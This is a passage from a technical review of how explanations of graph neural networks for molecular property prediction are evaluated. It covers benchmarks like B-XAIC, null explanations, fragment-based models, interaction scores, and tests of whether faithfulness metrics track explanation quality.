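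Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, built a benchmark that includes such cases. It has 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and seven yes-or-no tasks:

- Does the molecule contain boron?
- Does it contain phosphorus?
- Does it contain a halogen?
- Does it contain indole?
- Does it contain any of 480 patterns known to cause false positives in drug screening (called PAINS)?
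- Does it have more than four rings?
- Does it have a ring of more than six atoms?

When part of the molecule determines the answer, Proszewska and colleagues label those atoms and bonds as important and score the explainer with AUROC. They call these labels a subgraph explanation, and use the term null explanation when no part matters more than another. Null explanations make up 97.8% of the boron task and 63.2% of the indole task, so a benchmark that dropped them would ignore most of the data in both. They make up only 1.3% of the ring-counting task, presumably the molecules with no rings.

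Proszewska and colleagues score a null explanation by checking for outliers. Let Q1 and Q3 be the first and third quartiles of the importance scores, and let IQR = Q3 − Q1. A score is an outlier if it is below Q1 − 1.5·IQR or above Q3 + 1.5·IQR. The explainer gets 1 for the molecule if there are no outliers and 0 otherwise.

Suppose eight atoms score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.30. Q1 is 0.1175 and Q3 is 0.1425, so the upper limit is 0.18 and the last atom is an outlier. It would still be the only outlier if all the scores were multiplied by 100 or increased by 5. Proszewska and colleagues wanted this property because explainers use very different scales. On null graphs, one explainer may score every atom near zero and another around 4.5.

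The table shows some of their results for atom scores on GIN, the most accurate of their GNNs, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Explainer | Subgraph score | Null score |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

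Guided Backpropagation is the best at finding a pattern, but when there is no pattern it highlights something anyway in 59% of cases. PGMExplainer and SubgraphX are worse at finding a pattern but better at highlighting nothing when there is none, and Deconvolution does fairly well on both. For bonds, Deconvolution's null score falls to 0.38, and PGExplainer has the best subgraph score (0.72) but a null score of 0.02.

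Deconvolution's good result on atoms may not be robust. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, tuned their own GINs for the same seven tasks, and Deconvolution's subgraph scores averaged only 0.47. It scored 0.07 on halogens, which means it ranked them near the bottom of almost every list. It evidently distinguished the halogens from the rest of the molecule, so a different treatment of signs might explain part of the gap between the two results.

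#### What the null score tests

The null score detects isolated spikes but doesn't test whether parts are scored equally. If eight atoms score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, the explainer has ranked them strictly and evenly, but none of the scores is an outlier. An explainer that gave every atom a random number between 0 and 1 would pass almost every time. Its AUROC would be about 0.5, so its average over the two kinds of explanation would be about 0.75. Only three of the 14 explainers that Proszewska and colleagues tested on atoms have a higher average. They advise against relying on the average because it can hide a weakness in one of the two settings, as it would here.

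The test can also fail an explainer that is almost exactly right. If 34 atoms have identical scores and one differs by a rounding error, the IQR is zero and that atom counts as an outlier. Explainers that return only 0s and 1s fail if they highlight a tenth of the atoms but pass if they highlight half, because the IQR is then 1 and no score lies outside the limits. This may explain part of SubgraphX's high null score, depending on how the benchmark converted its subgraphs to scores.

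When Proszewska and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 3 IQRs, Guided Backpropagation's null score rose from 0.22 to 0.82, so the absolute values mean little, although the order of the explainers stayed broadly the same. They describe the test as a minimum requirement and add the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all parts have equal scores and approaches 1 when one part has the entire score. For bonds, several explainers have a Gini coefficient of 1.000. Under the usual formula, the coefficient can't exceed (n − 1)/n for n parts, or about 0.97 for 35 parts, so the reported values can't be ordinary averages over single molecules and are hard to interpret.

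A more direct test of equality would compare an explainer's highest score on molecules without boron with the scores it gives boron atoms in other molecules. If the highest score is only a small fraction of the boron scores, a reader would hardly notice that the scores on the boron-free molecules are uneven. This test works only if the explainer uses the same scale for every molecule, as Integrated Gradients does.

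### Equal in the rule, unequal in the model

The symmetry argument is a proof, but it covers few of the pairs that matter in practice. Attaching a single group to a benzene ring leaves only a mirror symmetry. The six ring atoms then fall into four classes: the atom that carries the group, the two next to it, the two after those, and the one opposite. Adding a different group elsewhere on the ring removes the mirror symmetry too, unless the two groups are directly opposite each other.

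In the phenyl example from McCloskey and colleagues, Integrated Gradients scored the ring atoms 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07. The ring was attached to other atoms, so a GNN could have treated its six atoms differently without breaking any symmetry. The scores form two equal pairs and two single values, as one would expect for a ring with one attached group. The differences may therefore accurately describe the model.

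In a conjunction or a redundant rule, the parts matter equally under the rule, but a trained GNN might not rely on them equally. Proszewska and colleagues replaced the important atoms with carbon and measured F1 using the original labels. F1 fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, so the GIN depended on those atoms. For PAINS it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, which suggests that the GIN also used something else. Even for indole, replacing all the important atoms at once doesn't establish that the GIN relied on each of them equally.

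In a second experiment, Proszewska and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for the GIN on between 22 and 100 small molecules per task by deleting every possible subset of atoms. Because the values are exact, any mismatch with the labels comes from the GIN or from the effects of deletion. For boron and phosphorus, the important atoms always ranked above the unimportant ones. For PAINS, the AUROC averaged 0.77, and in one molecule it was 0.10, which means that almost all the important atoms ranked below the unimportant ones. An explainer that reported the exact values perfectly would have scored far worse on that molecule than random guessing.

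Unfamiliar graphs could explain some of this, since a molecule with half its atoms deleted is unlike any in ChEMBL. But the same GIN recognised boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole almost perfectly in randomly assembled molecules, so unfamiliar inputs don't always cause errors.

The same doubt applies to null explanations. Proszewska and colleagues attribute the low null scores of gradient-based methods to the GIN's output, which remains more sensitive to some atoms than to others even when none is relevant. If so, the explanations reflect a real feature of the GIN, and the null score penalises them for it. This penalty is reasonable if the purpose is to keep chemists from pursuing meaningless highlights, but it doesn't measure how faithful an explanation is to the GIN.

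Symmetric parts therefore have no order among themselves. Parts that are equal only according to the rule also have none if the GNN learned the rule in that form, which has to be checked. Neither case rules out ranking altogether, because two tied parts may both rank above a third.

### Tiers

The simplest compromise is a reference that ranks parts in tiers and treats parts within a tier as equal. In the nine-atom molecule, the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds must share a tier because they are symmetric, but that tier can rank above or below the carbon–nitrogen bond. The concordance index works with such a reference because it skips tied pairs.

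Skipping pairs within a tier means that an explainer isn't penalized for scoring them differently. A benchmark can measure these false differences separately, using symmetric parts of the molecule. Explainer A's scores differ by 0.02 between the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds and by 0.02 between the two ring bonds nearest the nitro group. Since the true differences are zero, 0.02 is a rough estimate of A's noise, and we shouldn't read an order into gaps of that size elsewhere in the molecule.

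### Ranking whole substructures

If the atoms of a ring work as a unit, one can rank the ring as a unit instead. Musiał and colleagues built a GNN called SEAL that does this by design. It first splits a molecule into fragments using a variant of BRICS, a set of rules for cutting bonds that chemists know how to make. It then computes

prediction = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K + b

where c₁ to c_K are the contributions of the K fragments and b is a constant. The contributions put the fragments in order, and the question of which ring atom mattered most doesn't arise.

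Messages can still pass between fragments, so a fragment's contribution may partly reflect its neighbours. SEAL therefore uses separate weights for messages within and between fragments, and training penalises the between-fragment weights. A strong penalty makes it easier to tell where a contribution came from, but it can reduce accuracy. Musiał and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that didn't significantly hurt performance. For PAINS this meant no penalty, so a fragment's rank in that task may depend heavily on what surrounds it.

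The table compares SEAL's subgraph scores on B-XAIC with the best of six explainers that Musiał and colleagues applied to GIN.

| Task | SEAL | Best other explainer |
|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Indole | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| PAINS | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Halogens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phosphorus | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Boron | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 0.34 | 0.67 |

SEAL does best where the pattern is a whole ring or group. It does worse on boron because boron often sits inside a larger fragment that the rules don't split, so SEAL highlights the neighbouring atoms too. On large rings its explanations are worse than chance, even though its predictions on that task have an AUROC of 0.99. So contributions can add up exactly to an accurate prediction and still highlight the wrong part of the molecule. These scores use important/unimportant labels, so they don't measure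 whether SEAL orders two important fragments correctly.

It is easier to keep an ordinary GNN and add up its atom scores within each fragment. But one has to decide whether to add signed scores or their magnitudes, and whether to divide by the fragment's size. Suppose one fragment has three atoms scoring 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and another has a single atom scoring 0.3. The signed scores total 0.2 and 0.3, so the second fragment ranks first. The magnitudes total 1.0 and 0.3, which reverses the order.

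Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026), in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, measured how much these choices matter for compounds that inhibit BACE, an enzyme. They counted how often the top-ranked fragment contained a group known to be relevant, and the rate ranged from 22% to 43% depending on the convention. To avoid choosing a convention, they trained a GNN on graphs whose nodes are fragments, and its rate was 28%. This removes an arbitrary decision but doesn't show that the resulting order is better.

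Fragments also need to match the parts of the molecule that matter. The best-known active group in BACE inhibitors appears in 52% of the test molecules, and BRICS split it in every one, so no ranking of those fragments could put the whole group first.

Explainers may still disagree when there are fewer parts to rank. With fragments as nodes, Spearman's rho between Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer averaged 0.33 on BACE and 0.84 on a smaller dataset for another enzyme, PTR1. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner suggest that agreement rises as the number of fragments falls, from 7.2 per molecule on BACE to 4.4 on PTR1. But on a third dataset, with 4.5 fragments per molecule, rho was only 0.27.

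### Scoring interactions

Neither tiers nor fragments show why parts are tied. As the earlier OR and AND examples showed, two parts can have equal Shapley values whether the prediction requires both or either one is enough.

Interaction scores separate the two cases by giving groups of parts their own scores. One version, the Möbius interaction, is the output for a group minus everything already accounted for by smaller groups within it. With v(S) defined as for Shapley values, and an output of zero when no parts are present, the interactions of two parts a and b are

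m(a) = v(a), m(b) = v(b), m(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b)

| | m(a) | m(b) | m(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either enough | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction means the parts need each other, and a negative one means they can replace each other. The Shapley value does not show this difference because it splits each interaction equally among the parts involved.

GraphSHAP-IQ, the shortcut for exact Shapley values described earlier, can also compute interactions for groups of any size. This is feasible because many of a GNN's Möbius interactions are zero (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025, *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*). People usually limit the group size, because a list of scores for every group of nine atoms would be unreadable.

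That limit can bring back the original problem. The indole rule is a single interaction among nine atoms, with no interactions among smaller groups. Proszewska and colleagues point out that a method limited to pairs has to spread the effect over the 36 pairs of indole atoms, although the true interaction of every pair is zero. Any ranking of those pairs would therefore be based on artefacts. The problem is worse with trained models, because even on tasks the GIN solved almost perfectly, its exact interactions were spread over many groups instead of matching the rule's single term.

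## How to tell whether an evaluation score can be trusted

A metric is only useful if it gives better explanations better scores. Researchers can test this by taking an explanation they know to be good, damaging it in known steps, and checking whether the less damaged version gets the better score. This should happen nearly every time if the metric tracks quality, and about half the time if it is unrelated to quality.

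### Damaging explanations on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ran this test on six metrics. They used 13 real datasets, all of them tables rather than graphs. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset and explained each model with four methods, including SHAP and LIME. Each explanation was a set of curves, one per feature, showing how the prediction depends on that feature's value. For example, a curve might show how a wine's predicted quality changes with its alcohol content.

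They damaged each explanation in four ways. Three added random noise with a standard deviation 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's. The fourth shuffled the values along each curve, so the effects kept their sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation the better score; 0.5 is what chance would give.

| Metric | Least noise | Most noise | Shuffled | Average of all four |
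|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's metric | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Sparseness | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Complexity | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Sparseness uses the Gini coefficient, and complexity uses entropy, to measure how concentrated an explanation is on a few features. Benchmarks often report them alongside measures of faithfulness, as if a more concentrated explanation were a better one. In this test, they gave the intact explanation the better score only about a third of the time. According to Selbæk and Hammer, noise inflates the effects of some features by chance, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Infidelity handled noise well but usually gave the shuffled version the better score, because shuffling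 preserves the sizes of the effects, which are largely what infidelity tests.

The paper's own metric adds up the curves to predict the model's output on new data and measures how accurate the predictions are. It did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Max-sensitivity passed, but it measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was the same for every input would get a perfect score. Noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, which probably explains why max-sensitivity detected the damage. The metrics might have ranked differently with another kind of damage. Selbæk and Hammer point out that three of the six metrics use attributions computed from the curves they damaged.

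The equivalent of the shuffle on a graph would be to reassign an explainer's scores among the edges at random. This would not change the Gini coefficient or entropy, because both depend only on the scores and not on which edge has which score.

### Damaging the motif

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses controlled damage to test a new metric for graphs, robust fidelity. This metric makes smaller changes to the graph than ordinary fidelity, so the altered graph stays closer to the training data. Robust Fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with 10% probability, and robust Fidelity− keeps each edge outside the explanation with 90% probability. Both average the GNN's output over 50 random samples, and neither requires retraining.

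Zheng and colleagues tested each metric by starting with the labelled motif as the explanation, then removing between 0% and 90% of its edges and adding between 0% and 90% of the graph's other edges. They computed Spearman's rho between the metric and the edit distance, the number of edges by which the altered explanation differs from the motif. Fidelity+ should fall as the distance grows, so its ideal correlation is −1.

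| Dataset | GCN, ordinary Fidelity+ | GCN, robust Fidelity+ | GIN, ordinary Fidelity+ | GIN, robust Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

This is a large improvement. However, fidelity tends to be higher for bigger explanations, so Zheng and colleagues held the share of added edges fixed within each correlation and then averaged the results. The correlations therefore show that robust fidelity detects missing motif edges, but not that it detects false ones.

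For the GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions of the metric rated the most damaged explanations best. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, it may not rely on the grids, and the labels rather than the metric could be wrong about what it uses.

They also tested AUROC, found a correlation of −1.00 in all eight cases, and concluded that this verifies AUROC as a measure of correctness. But the result follows from the definitions. Suppose the damaged explanation is missing a share x of the motif's m edges and includes a share y of the graph's other n − m edges. Its edges all score 1 and the rest score 0, so

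AUROC = 1 − (x + y) / 2

edit distance = x·m + y·(n − m)

If y is fixed, AUROC must fall whenever the edit distance rises. Both measure errors against the same labels, so their agreement isn't evidence that the GNN used the labelled edges.

### Comparing rankings of explainers

Another way to test a metric is to check whether it ranks several explainers in the right order. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, did this for a metric that handles out-of-distribution inputs by filling in the missing parts of the graph. A second network, trained on the same dataset, generates plausible full graphs around the explanation, and the metric averages the GNN's predictions for them. They call this deconfounded evaluation because an unusual graph can change the prediction regardless of what the explanation contains. In one synthetic graph,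 the GNN gave the "house" class a probability of 0.21 when given the house alone, but 0.70 when given a less informative subgraph.

Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by this metric and by precision against the labels, then computed Spearman's rho between the two rankings. They did the same for the usual method, which gives the GNN only the explanation. Their third dataset, film-review sentences converted to graphs, has no labels, so 70 volunteers chose the best explanations instead.

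| Dataset | Explanation alone | Deconfounded |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 (trees with planted motifs) | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| MNIST superpixels (handwritten digits) | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Graph-SST2 (film reviews) | 0.657 | 0.714 |

With six explainers, a rho of 0.943 means that the two rankings differ only by the swap of two adjacent explainers. Only six of the 720 possible orders match the reference at least that closely, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. On the film reviews, though, the improvement in rho is the smallest possible for six explainers without ties.

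The deconfounded scores behind these rankings are often close together. On the digits, they ranged only from 10.8% to 12.3%, although the explainers' precision ranged from 2% to 58%. The metric is much weaker at comparing explanations from a single explainer. For GNNExplainer on the digits, its correlation with precision rose from −0.11 to only 0.17. The metric may help someone choose an explainer, but it is little help in judging a particular explanation.

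Even the ranking of explainers didn't hold up when Fang and colleagues tested deconfounded evaluation on digit graphs. Four of their six explainers were the same, and they measured agreement with the labels by recall instead of precision. GNNExplainer agreed best with the labels in both studies, but deconfounded evaluation ranked it first in one and last in the other. Fang and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.20 between deconfounded evaluation and recall, but their figure is the share of explainer pairs that both measures rank in the same order. That is 3 of 15 pairs, far fewer than expected by chance. On three other datasets, the two measures agreed on 10 or 11 pairs.

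Fang and colleagues' metric, OAR, agreed with recall on 14 or 15 of the 15 pairs of explainers on every dataset. Each explainer tends to select similar patterns, so results for six explainers might not apply to a new one. They therefore also scored random subgraphs with different levels of recall. OAR still tracked recall, while scores from the older metrics tended to drop at the highest levels of recall.

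### Using labels to judge their replacements

Metrics like OAR are meant to work without labels, which is useful partly because labels may not describe what the GNN used. Judging these metrics by precision or recall is therefore circular. If a GNN relies on half of a motif, a metric that correctly prefers that half will score worse for disagreeing with the labels. Both Wu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not match the GNN's decision process exactly, but consider them informative enough for a comparison. That is reasonable for identifying a metric that fails badly, but less so for choosing between two metrics that both agree with the labels fairly well. A user study doesn't solve the problem, because volunteers can judge only whether an explanation looks sensible.

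The circularity is worse for metrics that score order. For the four rankings of the eight-edge graph, precision among the top four is 1 for P and Q and 0.75 for R and S. The deletion curve puts P first and R a close second, with Q and S tied far behind. If each ranking came from a different explainer, Spearman's rho between the explainers' order by precision and their order by deletion curve would be 0.24. A researcher would conclude that the deletion curve was a poor metric, mainly because it ranked R above Q, even though the curve in that example comes from the true contributions.

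### Explanations known to be wrong

One way to avoid relying on labels is to train a GNN whose explanations are known to be wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) did this in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. They used self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone.

This design can still produce unfaithful explanations, because the extractor can signal the class through its choice of nodes. In one dataset used by Azzolin and colleagues, the class depends on whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes. Every graph also contains one irrelevant green node and one irrelevant violet node. The extractor can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, then select the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The classifier learns this code and predicts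 perfectly, but the explanation omits the nodes that determined the answer. Azzolin and colleagues proved that several popular architectures can reach the best possible accuracy this way.

They then deliberately trained three architectures to give such explanations, for example by highlighting background pixels in images of digits or punctuation in sentences. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases. They measured how many of these explanations each faithfulness metric rejected. Sufficiency metrics reject an explanation if changing the rest of the graph changes the prediction, while necessity metrics reject it if changing the explanation doesn't change the prediction. The table shows the percentage rejected for one architecture, GSAT.

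| Metric | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Fidelity− | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Robust Fidelity− | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Suf | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Suf keeps the explanation and replaces the rest of the graph with parts of another graph. EST, which Azzolin and colleagues propose, also keeps the explanation but tries many combinations of the other nodes and edges. No metric in the table is reliable on every dataset. Robust Fidelity−, Suf and EST rejected nearly all the bad explanations on the digit dataset, but on the coloured-node dataset EST accepted about half of them and the other two accepted almost all.

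In the coloured-node example, Robust Fidelity− deletes only edges, so the numbers of red and blue nodes don't change. Fidelity− deletes everything except the explanation. If that leaves a single green node, there are equal numbers of red and blue nodes (zero of each), and the extractor selects the green node again. The prediction stays the same, so the explanation passes.

A metric that rejected every explanation would score 100% on this test, so it also matters whether a metric accepts good explanations. Suf wrongly rejected some that contained all the relevant information, which makes its high percentages less impressive. EST did better. When Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT normally on the digits, its explanations matched the digits fairly well (AUROC 0.83), and EST rejected only 2% of them. But on the sentences, the normally trained GSAT returned the whole graph as its explanation,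 and EST rejected none of those explanations. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that EST can't detect irrelevant parts that appear alongside the relevant ones.

The same training method can produce explanations that closely match the labels even though the GNN also relies on something else. A high AUROC against the labels therefore does not rule out such reliance.

### The missing test

All the graph tests above check whether a metric can distinguish the parts that belong in an explanation from those that don't. None of them corrupts the order of the important parts. This reflects how the field generally evaluates explanations. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) compares the criteria used in 19 earlier papers. These include sufficiency, necessity, robustness and sparsity, but not the order of parts. The paper's framework uses a cutoff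 to convert scores to subgraphs before evaluating them, so that different models can be compared.

A test of order would need two separate kinds of damage:

1. Take a white-box GNN and graphs in which several parts made clearly different contributions. Use the true contributions as the intact explanation.
2. Shuffle the scores within the important set only, so that every important part still ranks above every unimportant one. Reverse more pairs at each step.
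3. Return to the intact explanation and damage only the boundary. Move unimportant parts above important ones, but keep the order within each group.
4. At each step, record how often the metric prefers the less damaged version, counting ties as half.
5. As a control, shuffle the scores of parts that are truly tied, such as symmetric bonds. The metric's score should not change.

In the eight-edge example, Q reverses the order of the important edges in P, which puts six pairs in the wrong order. The ranking T, a b e f g c d h, also has six pairs in the wrong order, but each pair has one important edge and one unimportant edge.

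| Metric | P (intact) | Q (damaged within the set) | T (damaged across the boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.886 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| NDCG, linear gain | 1 | 0.649 | 0.966 |
| Pertinence | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

AUROC can't detect the damage in Q, because it ignores order within a group. Tau-b compares the explanation with a reference that ranks a, b, c and d without ties, so it detects the damage in both Q and T and penalises them equally. NDCG also detects both but scores Q far lower, because the edge with half of the importance comes fourth in Q. Pertinence misses the damage in T because the test stops once the prediction changes, and removing a and b is enough to change it.

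For these metrics, the results on a small additive example follow from the formulas. An experiment would be more useful for metrics that depend on how a GNN responds to altered graphs, such as EdgeRank or a version of OAR that scores the top edge, then the top two, and so on. On a trained GNN, unfamiliar inputs could hide a real difference in order or create a false one. Amara and colleagues' Truth, Inverse and Random controls don't show whether this happens, because they change which edges rank at the top but don't test a known order among the labelled edges.

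Zheng, Wu, Fang and Azzolin and their colleagues don't report a within-set shuffle in the main text of their papers. Their results support using some metrics to test whether an explainer found the right parts, but provide no evidence that any of those metrics can detect when the parts are in the wrong order.
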